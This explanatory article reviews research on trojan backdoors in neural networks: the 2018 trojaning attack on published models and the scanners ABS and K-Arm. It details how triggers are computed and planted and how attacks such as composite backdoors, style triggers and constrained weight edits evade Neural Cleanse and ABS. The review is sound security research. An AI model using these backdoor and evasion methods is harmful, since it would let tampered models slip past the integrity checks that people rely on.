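# Yingqi Liu on trojan backdoors in neural networks and how to detect them

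## Yingqi Liu and the 2018 trojaning attack on neural networks

Yingqi Liu is a computer scientist who studies trojans in neural networks, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network and that appear only when an input contains a secret pattern. He did his doctorate at Purdue University under Xiangyu Zhang, whose group works on the security of software and AI models. His dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), covers both planting trojans and finding them. He has since moved to Microsoft, where he works in security research. The most recent source for this job that can be dated is Purdue University's page *Xiangyu Zhang*, which lists courses up to autumn 2024.

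"Backdoor" is another word for trojan. The trigger is a secret pattern, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, a few odd words in a sentence or a hiss in a recording. The target label is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to that label.

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up the weighted outputs of the layer before it, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on one number, its activation. Training sets the weights, which make up nearly all of the finished network. An analyst can look for malicious behaviour in an ordinary program by reading its code, but nobody can read a matrix of weights that way, so a trojan can go unnoticed in a network.

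The standard way to plant a trojan is to poison the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The customer checks the network's accuracy on held-out data, so the trojan must leave ordinary accuracy intact. A dishonest trainer stamps the trigger on copies of some training images, gives them the target label and trains on the mixture. In an expanded 2019 version, Gu, Kang Liu (not Yingqi Liu) and colleagues reported that poisoning 10% of the data was enough to plant a trojan in a network that reads handwritten digits. A yellow square the size of a Post-it note made a trojaned traffic-sign detector classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and the detector's average accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 percentage points.

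### An attack on finished models

The BadNets attacker controls the training, but Yingqi Liu and six co-authors studied what an attacker could do after training is over. They published *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* as a Purdue technical report in 2017 and presented a revised version in February 2018 at NDSS, a leading computer security conference. In the conference version, they assume an attacker who has downloaded a published model and can read and change every weight, but who has none of the training data and had no part in the training. This assumption is realistic because people who publish models often keep the data to themselves for privacy or copyright reasons. In their example, the attacker alters a self-driving network so that the car makes a U-turn at a certain roadside sign, then puts the network back online. Attacks from 2026 that edit a few neurons in a large language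 model start from much the same position.

Liu and colleagues tested the obvious method, which is to stamp a trigger on images from another dataset and train the model a little further on them. They used VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people, and photographs of people who were not in its training set. The trigger then worked on 99% of stamped pictures of these people but on only 36% of stamped pictures of people from the original training set. Such further training changes the weights only slightly, and the model's existing association between a face and a name outweighed the new one between the trigger and a name.

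They also tried starting with an arbitrary logo, finding the neurons that respond to it and strengthening the links from those neurons to the outputs. That gave 65% accuracy on clean images and 64% on images stamped with the logo. They found that an arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons weakly and none strongly, so they instead computed a trigger that the network already responds to strongly.

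### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a mask, which sets the trigger's shape and position, such as a square in a corner or the outline of the Apple logo. The attacker then chooses an inner neuron. Some neurons hardly react to anything in the masked region, and Liu and colleagues found that these tend to have weak connections. They therefore choose the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest sum of absolute values.

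The attacker then adjusts the pixels inside the mask by gradient descent until that neuron fires strongly. The loss is (v − f(x))², where f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and v is a high target value. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel, sets this gradient to zero outside the mask, and adjusts the pixels inside slightly to lower the loss. The final pattern is the trigger.

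In the face network, this procedure picked neuron 81 on a layer near the output, and the tuned square raised its activation from 0 to 107.06. A randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. After retraining, the trojan built on neuron 81 worked on 91.6% of stamped pictures of people in the original data, compared with 47.4% for the random neuron. Accuracy on clean pictures was 71.7% with neuron 81 and 57.3% with the random neuron. On stamped pictures of strangers, however, even the random neuron reached 99.7%. Strangers are evidently easier because the model has no strong prediction to override, so the figures for the original data are the better test of the attack.

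In the second phase, the attacker generates images to replace the missing training data. For each of the 2,622 labels, the attacker starts from an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset and changes the pixels until the model assigns the image to that label with high confidence. The result rarely looks like the person, but it works for retraining because it only has to represent what the model associates with the label. A smoothing step removes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the model might otherwise learn as features. Liu and colleagues report that omitting this step lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points, although the two accuracies they print, 71.4% and 69.7%, differ by 1.7.

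The attacker then adds each reconstructed image to the retraining set twice, once unaltered with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and given the target label. The attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, which saves a lot of time. Retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label. Without this weakening, the model would start to misidentify ordinary faces as the target.

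Liu and colleagues compared triggers tuned to excite an inner neuron with triggers tuned to excite the target's output neuron directly, holding everything else equal. Both versions kept 78.0% accuracy on clean images. On stamped images from the original data, the inner-neuron trigger succeeded 100% of the time and the output-neuron trigger 18.7%; on stamped outside images, the figures were 100% and 39.7%. They attribute the gap to the masked pixels' weak influence on the output and to the lack of later layers to retrain when the chosen neuron is in the last layer. The output-neuron trigger did push its own neuron to 0.987, close to the maximum of 1, but the algorithm computes triggers on an otherwise blank input, and the pattern usually failed when a real face surrounded it.

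Targeting more neurons did not improve the attack. In the face model, the attack's success rate on the original data fell from 86.8% with one neuron to 81.3% with two and 53.4% with the whole layer, because the trigger can barely change many of the neurons in a layer. The best layer to attack was usually one in the middle, because a neuron near the input responds to only a small part of the trigger, and attacking near the output leaves too little of the network to retrain.

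### Results in five applications

Liu and colleagues applied the attack to five networks. They tested each network on the dataset that came with it, which they had not used for the attack. They also tested all but the driving network on similar data from other sources.

| Application | Trigger | Clean accuracy lost | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | stamp over 7% of the image | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
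| Speech recognition | noise over 10% of the recording | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | stamp over 7% of the image | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 5 words out of 64 | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Simulated driving | roadside billboard | none | steering error rises from 0.018 to 0.393 | no test |

The driving network controls a car in a simulator, and the retraining taught it to steer slightly right when a particular billboard is in view. The small errors added up because each turn of the wheel affects the next camera image, and the car ended up off the track.

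Larger triggers made the attack more successful and reduced the loss of clean accuracy, but they were easier to see. With a stamp over 4% of the image, the face attack succeeded on 71.5% of the original data, and clean accuracy fell by 22.8 points. At 7%, it succeeded on 98.8% and clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points. At 10%, it always succeeded and clean accuracy did not fall. (The numbers in the table differ because the stamp there has a different shape.) Speech followed the same pattern, with success rising from 82.8% when noise covered 5% of the recording to 100% at 15%. Trojans in general do not need large triggers. In *TROJANZOO*, a 2020 benchmark of twelve attacks including this one, Pang, Zhang and colleagues found that a single-pixel trigger gives over 95% success for many of them.

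The sentence classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, was the hardest target. Liu and colleagues cut the details from the conference paper but give them in the technical report. With the one-word trigger "affirming", 75.3% of sentences came out positive. Three words raised the rate to 76.6%, and the five words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless" raised it to 90.8%. Liu and colleagues meant to use neutral words, but "affirming" and "ruthless" are not neutral. Because the model has only two labels and the definition of success does not exclude sentences that were already positive, some of the 75.3% would presumably have come out positive without the trigger.

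People who download a model often adapt it to a new task by retraining its last layers, which is called transfer learning. To see whether a trojan survives this, Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age network to recognise gender. The target label no longer existed, so they measured how much the trigger reduced accuracy instead. A clean network retrained the same way scored 76.7% on plain images and 74.8% on images stamped with the trigger. The trojaned network scored 76.2% on plain images but 56.0% on stamped ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker can therefore still make the retrained network less accurate, but can no longer choose its output. Gu and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% with the trigger, when they retrained a poisoned detector of American traffic signs on Swedish ones.

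An attacker also needs people to download the altered model. Liu and colleagues suggested making it look better than the original by adding the public benchmark data to the retraining set. This raised the benchmark score of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, by 2.7 points, and the trojan still had a 99% success rate. They acknowledge that the gain is overfitting, since the model trains on the same dataset that the user will test it on. Adding the benchmark data can also weaken the trojan. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the score rose by 0.3 points and the trojan's success rate on the original data was 66.4%.

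### How far the numbers bear out the claims

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues put the chance of setting off the trojan at "nearly 100%". The average rate over the four classifiers is 96.6% on original data and 97.2% on outside data. The claim is fair for images and speech but generous for sentences, where the rates are 90.8% and 88.6%. Success also depends on how visible the trigger is. With a square trigger on the face model, success on the original data fell from 98.8% when the stamp was opaque to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. The paper's summary of the five applications lists the face trigger as 70% transparent with a 95.5% success rate, but the entry should most likely read 70% opaque.

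Independent measurements support the high success rates. The team released its code and trojaned models, and Wang, Yao and colleagues tested two of the face models in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on detecting trojans. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the model with a square trigger and 97.6% of the time on the one with a watermark. They also found that a much smaller pattern could set off the same trojan. The square covered about 3,480 pixels, but a pattern equivalent to about 311 pixels, in a different part of the image, was enough. Wang and colleagues explained that an attack that works through chosen inner neurons inevitably disturbs others too, so a wider range of patterns can work as a trigger.

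The claims about speed need more correction. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that the attack takes "minutes to hours", and in the evaluation that it can trojan a very complex model within a single day. For the face model, computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218, but reconstructing the training data took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The slides for their conference talk correctly give the time as "several days". Reconstruction took so long because the model has 2,622 labels, one for each person, and each label took roughly two minutes. The other four networks each took from under two hours to about seven hours. All of this ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, so the attack still needs little computation compared with the original training, which can take weeks or months.

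Liu and colleagues tested blurring, a known defence against small malicious changes to an image, on a trojaned face model that they had also retrained to do worse on blurred clean images. They concluded that blurring lowers clean accuracy and attack success by similar amounts, so no user would accept the trade-off. This claim, too, fails on the original data. A blurring window three pixels wide lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and attack success by 14, and a window of eight lowered them by about 9 and 34 points. The trojan held up only on pictures of strangers, where it worked at least 98% of the time at every setting. Blurring is more effective than they concluded, but it is still a poor defence, since the trigger worked on about half of the original data even at the widest setting.

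### The proposed defence

Liu and colleagues covered defence in one paragraph and one chart. Retraining strengthens the connections into the target label, so a trojaned model should favour that label even when it makes mistakes. A user could therefore check whether the model's wrong answers are concentrated on one label. The original face model's errors were spread almost evenly over the labels, while label 14, the target, stood out among the trojaned version's errors.

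This is a very thin test. Liu and colleagues report that the other trojaned models behaved similarly but give no figures for them, and they don't say how concentrated the wrong predictions must be on one label to count as suspicious. They also didn't check how often a clean model would wrongly appear trojaned, which could happen if its training data were unbalanced. It is also unclear whether the inputs behind the chart carried the trigger. If they did, a user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't repeat the check.

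Wang and colleagues tested the idea on their own models, and it consistently failed on one, a traffic-sign classifier with a trojan planted by the BadNets method. They argued that a trojan can affect errors on ordinary inputs unpredictably, and that the skew need not appear in every network. Liu and colleagues had left other defences to future work, and the scanner that followed in 2019, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), examines the inner neurons instead of the errors.

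## Artificial Brain Stimulation, the 2019 scanner

Someone who downloads a network does not know what its trigger looks like, but can search for a pattern that works like one. This search, called trigger inversion, uses gradient descent, as the 2018 attack did to compute its triggers. Earlier in 2019, Wang and colleagues showed with Neural Cleanse that trigger inversion could expose trojaned models. ABS is largely a response to the weaknesses of their method.

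### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Neural Cleanse treats every label in turn as if it were the target. For each label y it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The stamped version of an image x is then (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and gradient descent adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

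over a set of clean images. The first term is large when the network f does not assign the stamped image to y. The second is the total size of the mask, and the scanner tunes λ so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to y. The result is roughly the smallest pattern that does the job. For an ordinary label that pattern has to be large, because it must overpower the real content of every image. For the target label a small one is enough, because the trojan provides a shortcut.

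The scanner then scores each label by dividing its pattern's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. It counts a label as trojaned if the pattern is smaller than the median and the score is above 2. Wang and colleagues tried this on six trojaned models, including two face models from Liu's 2018 attack. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The scanner also wrongly flagged one label in one of the 2018 models and 23 in a different face network with 1,283 labels.

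On German traffic signs, the target label no longer stood out once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The outlier test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trojan, since small patterns were then no longer unusual. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the test cannot work with only two labels. The median lies halfway between the two pattern sizes, so both are equally far from it and the score is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

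The search can also find the wrong pattern. In one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target label was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding something that looked like a wing. A wing can also make the network classify images as "airplane", and the search has no way to distinguish it from the trigger.

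### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, looked for signs of a backdoor inside the network. The name refers to electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to neurons and observe the effect. The defender needs the trained network and at least one clean image per label, but not the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

Only the trigger distinguishes a poisoned image from its clean copy, so Liu and colleagues argue that the network learns the trigger as a very strong feature of the target label, and that one or a few inner neurons come to represent it. They call such a neuron compromised. When its activation falls within a certain range, the network gives the target label for almost any input. ABS tries to find these neurons by setting activations directly, so it doesn't need an input that would produce those activations.

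Artificial Brain Stimulation runs the network on a clean image and records every activation. It then picks one neuron, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values, and varies that neuron's activation, x. The output for each label i is then a function of x, called the neuron stimulation function, Zᵢ(x).

In networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the curve consists of straight pieces. Suppose the chosen neuron α outputs x and feeds a neuron γ in the next layer through a positive weight w, while γ's other inputs add up to a constant c. Then γ outputs max(0, w·x + c), which is zero up to the turning point x = −c/w and rises in a straight line after it. A neuron in the following layer adds up several such functions. Between two neighbouring turning points the sum is a straight line, and that neuron's own ReLU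 can add at most one new bend there.

An exact calculation would track all the turning points. With N neurons in each layer, the first layer after α can produce about N turning points, and each later layer can split every interval into about N more, so the worst case over k layers is O(N^k). Real networks have far fewer, but the exact calculation still took hours on a complex network. ABS therefore samples different values of x and feeds them into the rest of the network, starting from the recorded activation and moving outwards until the slopes stop changing. Where three neighbouring samples don't lie on a line, it takes more samples between them. It also staggers the sampling points from label to label, because a narrow peak that falls between the samples on one curve may show up as a bend on another.

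ABS then ranks the neurons. For each neuron, label and image, the lift is the highest point of the curve minus the label's output on the unmodified image. ABS keeps the smallest lift across all images that don't already belong to the label, since a compromised neuron should raise the label's output on every image, while an ordinary one may do so on only some. It scores the neuron by the gap between its most-lifted label and the next. Liu and colleagues describe a benign neuron that would have looked suspicious if ranked by lift alone. It raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts, probably because it represented a feature that the two classes share.

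### From a suspicious neuron to a trigger

A high peak is not yet proof, because no real input may be able to reach it. In a trojaned digit classifier, a benign neuron and a compromised one had similar curves. Across all the inputs, however, the benign neuron never rose above 1.8, where its curve was still flat, while the trigger drove the compromised neuron to 10.4. ABS therefore takes the ten highest-ranked neurons and tries to construct a trigger for each by minimising

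w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ + w₃·|m| − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

f₁ is the candidate's activation, and the minus sign makes the search increase it. The term f₂ measures how much the other neurons in the layer change, and keeping it small reproduces the conditions of the stimulation. Benign neurons tend to share their inputs with many others, so the search usually can't move one of them alone. Penalizing the mask size |m| keeps the trigger small, and a heavy extra penalty applies above a fixed limit. SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, compares the original x with the altered x′.

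That last term matters for feature-space triggers, which transform the whole image rather than adding a fixed patch of pixels. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters, Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish, and Gotham, which turns it a bluish black and white. To reconstruct a filter, ABS drops the mask and learns a simple formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. ABS cannot reconstruct more complicated transformations.

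The search only tries to increase the neuron's activation, and the loss has no term for the target label's output. If the neuron is compromised, activating it should make the model output the target label. A later version, which Liu prepared for the TrojAI competition, adds a term for the label. ABS uses 30% of the available images to build the trigger and the rest to test it. The share of test images that the model assigns to the target label when the trigger is applied is called the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, or REASR.

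Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small network that has two labels, "airplane" and "car". On a clean image, neuron α has an activation of 20 and its neighbour β has 0. ABS holds β at 0, varies α and finds that the output for "car" peaks sharply when α is near 70. Varying β produces no peak, so only α becomes a candidate. ABS then finds a pattern that raises α from 20 to 70, which raises the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. The network also classifies other images with this pattern as "car", so ABS reports a trojan.

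### Results on 321 models

The evaluation covered 177 trojaned and 144 benign models. Most studies of trojan defences at the time used fewer than ten. The team trojaned 170 of the models itself, using nine triggers: five patches, two faint patterns spread over the image, and the two filters. The other seven trojaned models came from earlier papers and included three from the 2018 attack. ABS scored 100% on all of these. It received one image per label.

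| Dataset | Highest REASR, benign models | REASR, trojaned models | ABS time | Neural Cleanse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 networks | 60–80% | 90–100% | 2–21 min | 6–23 min |
| German traffic signs, 3 networks | 33–65% | 93–100% | 4–26 min | 4–14 h |
| ImageNet photographs | 20% | 90–100% | 1.4 h | did not finish |
| Faces, 2,622 people | 10% | 100% | 5 h | did not finish |
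| Age recognition | 38% | 100% | 7 min | 7 min |
| US traffic-sign detector | 5% | 77–98% | 21 min | not applicable |

Within each row, the trojaned models score higher than the benign ones, but no single threshold works for every row because the lowest trojaned score is 77% and the highest benign score is 80%. Liu and colleagues propose comparing a candidate's score with the scores of 100 random neurons from the same model, but they report only the raw scores, not how often this rule is correct. The CIFAR-10 scores are also coarse. The dataset has ten labels, so ABS had at most ten images to test on, and a single image can account for the difference between 80% and 90%.

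ABS was never slower than Neural Cleanse, though the two took nearly the same time on the age network and the deepest CIFAR-10 network. Neural Cleanse slows down with more labels and ABS with more neurons. Stimulation took nearly all of ABS's five hours on the face network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) make the same general point in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*: methods that start from neurons are more precise about the mechanism but need a lot of computation on large models.

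Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 30 models from a public repository, without knowing whether any had a trojan. Two scored above 85%. One was an age classifier, in which the reconstructed pattern sent 88.1% of 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32. Liu and colleagues called this model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty"; the other 14 age models scored between 11% and 57%. The second was a gender classifier, in which the pattern sent 85.9% of images to "female". This is weaker evidence of a trojan, because other gender models scored 83% and 80%. Having only two labels presumably makes it much easier for a pattern to send most images to one of them.

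### The deer antlers

Two of the 20 benign models for one CIFAR-10 network reached 80%. In high-scoring benign models, Liu and colleagues found reconstructed "triggers" that resembled antlers and made the network classify images as deer. Because most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, some networks had learned to rely on antlers so heavily that an antler shape could override the rest of an image.

This is a natural trojan, a pattern that works like a trigger because the network learned a shortcut from its data. ABS's warning is a false alarm for a buyer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but it is correct for one who wants to know whether a small pattern can fool it. Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether the reconstructed pattern also occurs in ordinary images of the target label, and the group later built a separate method for telling natural features from planted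 ones.

Benign features are harder to distinguish from triggers when a trojan only has to affect one class. Liu and colleagues trained a network with ten triggers, each of which turned one class into the next. Given five extra images per label, ABS found nine of the ten. But in a benign network, "deer" now scored 100%, because antlers only had to turn images of one other class into "deer".

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

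Liu and colleagues report detection accuracies of 90% to 100% for ABS and conclude that it substantially outperforms Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 and the German signs, they report that Neural Cleanse found at most 33% of the trojans with patches or faint patterns when it had one image per label. With the full training set, it found 60% to 78% of these trojans in the networks the team had trojaned itself, but no more than a third of the filter trojans.

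These columns measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figure is a detection rate, the share of trojaned models for which it flagged the right label. The ABS figure is an average REASR, the share of images that the reconstructed triggers converted. A model with a REASR of 90% may be easy to detect, so the average could understate how well ABS did, but it cannot show how many models ABS would have caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Some of the averages also don't match the individual scores. The three trojaned US traffic-sign detectors scored 97%, 77% and 98%, an average of about 91%, but the comparison gives 100%.

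The choice of triggers favoured ABS too. Most covered about 6% of the image, and in a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found only 40% of triggers that size. It found every trigger of up to 4% and none above 6%. Wang and colleagues had used it to catch triggers of 7% in the 2018 face models and larger ones on traffic signs, so this limit does not apply to the method in general. The test on the face network, where Neural Cleanse ran for 96 hours without finishing, also put it at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had scanned models of that kind with a shortened search that drops unpromising labels early.

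ABS also depends on trigger size, although Liu and colleagues claim it doesn't. It needs a size limit for the mask, which they set at 6% in all their other experiments. With that limit, the REASR was 100% for triggers of up to 10% of the image but only 33% for triggers of 14%. Raising the limit to 25% brought every score back to 100%. Liu and colleagues don't report how the higher limit affects benign models, where it would also let the mask cover larger natural features, such as antlers.

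The advantage with few images is more convincing. Neural Cleanse has only the images to constrain its search, and with ten of them it can easily find a small pattern that works for a label with no backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried other settings for Neural Cleanse. The best raised its detection of patches and faint patterns on one network from 27% to 60%, but reduced the share of benign models it correctly identified from 100% to 72%.

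### What ABS assumes, and attempts to evade it

ABS assumes that each target label has one trigger, that this trigger works on nearly any input, and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Liu and colleagues state these assumptions and say that more advanced attacks may make the scanner ineffective. The one-neuron assumption is the most vulnerable because searching groups of neurons would mean trying a vast number of combinations.

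They tested it with three attacks that try to spread the trojan over many neurons. Each adds a penalty during the poisoned training:

- The network pays for differences in activation between neurons in the same layer, so that none stands out.
- The network pays for the average difference between its activations on clean and on stamped images.
- The network pays for the largest such difference.

The trojans always worked, and the team generally strengthened the penalty until accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points. ABS still detected every trojaned model, but it had to build triggers for 40 neurons instead of ten. This takes longer and gives a benign model four times as many chances to produce a high score. Liu and colleagues report no scores for benign models in this setting, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

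Outside tests were less favourable. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained a network with a trojan that activates only when a yellow triangle and a red square appear together, and ABS missed it. This confirms a limit that Liu and colleagues had stated when they excluded combined triggers. Veldanda and Garg could not run ABS on their other attacks because their version of the program supported only one dataset and one network design.

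The re-test by Qiu and colleagues is more damaging, because it used the kind of trojan that ABS was built for, a small white patch that works on any image. They ran the published code on two networks and two datasets and varied the share of poisoned training images. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time in every trojaned model, but ABS recognised only those with 50% poisoning. At 11% and 1.5%, its scores were about the same as for clean models. Liu and colleagues had trained models with 1%, 9% and 50% poisoning but reported one score for all three, without saying whether it was the average or the best.

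The software may explain part of the disagreement. Liu warns in the code's notes that it works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some network structures, so the traffic-sign results deserve less weight. But ABS failed on CIFAR-10 as well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the trojan in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across many. If they are right, the one-neuron assumption can fail even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the scanner.

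They also planted a trojan while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network, this time with 50% poisoning. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time, but the highest REASR on one CIFAR-10 network was 56%, compared with 58% for the clean version. Attackers who edit weights directly can also get past scanners that rely on trigger inversion, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin later found in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) found in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Neither team tested ABS itself.

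## Harder image triggers and the scanners built to find them

Neural Cleanse and ABS both rely on the trigger being small or simple, and ABS also relies on a single neuron revealing it. In 2020 Liu co-authored two attacks that violate these assumptions, the composite backdoor (as third author) and the deep feature space trojan (as second author). He and Guangyu Shen, also at Purdue, then shared first authorship of two new detection methods, K-Arm in 2021 and symmetric feature differencing in 2022.

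### A trigger made of ordinary features

In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to give the target label when certain things they already recognise appear together. This composite backdoor adds nothing foreign to an image. One face recogniser names two people correctly when each appears alone, but names a third person when both are in the picture. An object detector reports a traffic light when somebody holds an umbrella overhead. Any picture that combines the right people or objects triggers the backdoor, so a scanner has no fixed pattern to recover.

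The attacker has to control training and have the training data. Lin and colleagues first tried reconstructed training images, as in the 2018 attack, but these contained too few combinations of features. The trojan worked poorly and clean accuracy fell.

With real data, the trojan worked on 80.8% of test inputs in a photograph classifier, 85.6% for traffic signs, 86.3% for faces and 89.2% for news topics. The trigger in the news task is a text that combines sport and world news. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points in these four tasks. Lin and colleagues give an average success rate of 76.5%, but that average also includes scores for three object detectors, which use a different measure.

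Neural Cleanse relies on triggers being much smaller than the natural features of a class, and ABS relies on ordinary images hardly activating compromised neurons. Neither assumption holds here, because the trigger consists of natural features and the neurons involved respond to ordinary objects all the time. Neural Cleanse flags scores above 2, but it gave the trojaned photograph and traffic-sign classifiers 1.26 and 1.60, about the same as their clean versions. After four days, it had not finished scanning the face network's 1,283 labels. ABS could run only on the photograph classifier, where it scored the trojaned network 0.22 and the clean one 0.24. ABS did catch a version that had learned to recognise the seam between two joined pictures, and Lin and colleagues had to add harmless joined pictures to the training data to keep the network from learning this cue.

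They conclude that neither scanner can detect the attack, but the evidence is weak. Both scanners look for a pattern that changes the label of other images. In the photograph and traffic-sign tests, the two objects fill the whole picture, so there is no room to add them to an image of another class. The face network does have a trojan of the kind they look for, since adding the two faces to a third person's photograph worked 81.7% of the time, but neither scanner produced a result for that network.

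### A trigger made of style

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a change of style as the trigger. A generative network redraws a photograph as if it had been taken at sunset. The pixels change differently in every image, so no fixed patch can reproduce the effect.

Poisoning the training data with such images is not enough to hide the trojan. The network tends to learn the easiest feature the altered images share. In one example this was a purplish tint, so a plain colour filter also set off the trojan, and ABS could reconstruct that filter. Cheng and colleagues therefore search the trojaned network for simple triggers, much as ABS does, retrain it to ignore them, and repeat until the search finds none. After several rounds, fewer neurons react strongly to the trigger, and those that do tend to work in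 combination. This undermines ABS's assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough to set off the trojan.

After the initial poisoning, the attack succeeded on 97.8% to 99.9% of test images in seven of the nine networks, and on 85.2% and 92.0% in the other two, which were face networks. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. In the six networks for small photographs and traffic signs, the success rate was still at least 97% after the retraining.

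Neural Cleanse detected none of the nine networks, with scores between 1.31 and 1.92. ABS detected five before the retraining and none after it. Even before the retraining, it missed both face networks, the ImageNet network and one traffic-sign network, so the retraining accounts for only part of the evasion. A third scanner, trained on 1,000 clean and trojaned models, missed all three networks it could examine, but its training examples did not include this attack.

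Clean networks that were about 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs recognised just 55% to 61% of the sunset versions. Instagram filters reduced accuracy further, to between 30% and 35%. Cheng and colleagues describe the sunset trigger as stealthy because the images look natural and a clean network can still largely recognise them, but these results only partly support that description.

### K-Arm: choosing which labels to search

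A universal trojan sends images of any class to the target label, while a label-specific trojan affects only one victim class. To find both kinds, Neural Cleanse has to run one search for every label and another for every ordered pair of labels. With N labels, that makes

N + N(N − 1) = N² searches.

For 23 labels, the total is 23 + 506 = 529, and Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model with that many labels in 15 hours. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the total is one million.

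To save time, Neural Cleanse can run ten steps of the search for each label and continue only with the labels that have the smallest patterns. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that after a short warm-up, the true target label had the smallest pattern in only 60% to 70% of trojaned models. ABS can also discard the right candidate too early, because it normally examines only the top ten neurons. In one model, the compromised neuron ranked 134th.

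Shen and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid well and others, with unknown payouts, that might pay better. In K-Arm, each search is an arm. The scanner gives every arm two rounds, then repeatedly picks one arm for another round. A round ends when the search finds a smaller pattern that still works on more than 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the images without success.

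K-Arm picks an arm at random 30% of the time, so a slow starter gets another chance. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

(first pattern size − current size) / time spent + β / current size,

where β is a constant. The first term rewards a pattern that keeps shrinking and matters most early on. The second rewards a small pattern and takes over when progress slows. (Shen and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise progress and is presumably a slip.) A clean label may produce a small pattern early, but the pattern soon stops shrinking. By the end, the true target has the smallest pattern in about 90% of trojaned models. K-Arm reports a trojan if the smallest pattern is below a fixed limit.

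The warm-up still takes a long time when there are many labels. For universal trojans alone, an ImageNet model needs 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 rounds before K-Arm can start choosing. Shen and colleagues therefore screen the labels first. Poisoned training teaches the network to associate the ordinary content of stamped images with the target label, so that label tends to score fairly high on clean images too. K-Arm keeps a label only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet this left 20 labels, reducing the warm-up to 40 rounds.

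For label-specific trojans, K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction. If classes A and B look alike, a small natural feature can turn A into B, and another can usually turn B into A. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction, so K-Arm prioritizes pairs where a pattern is much easier to find in one direction than in the other.

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on clean models and models with patch triggers from TrojAI, a US government program that tests trojan scanners in competitive rounds. The table gives accuracy and average time per model.

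| Scanner | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with screening | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with screening and the two-way search | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

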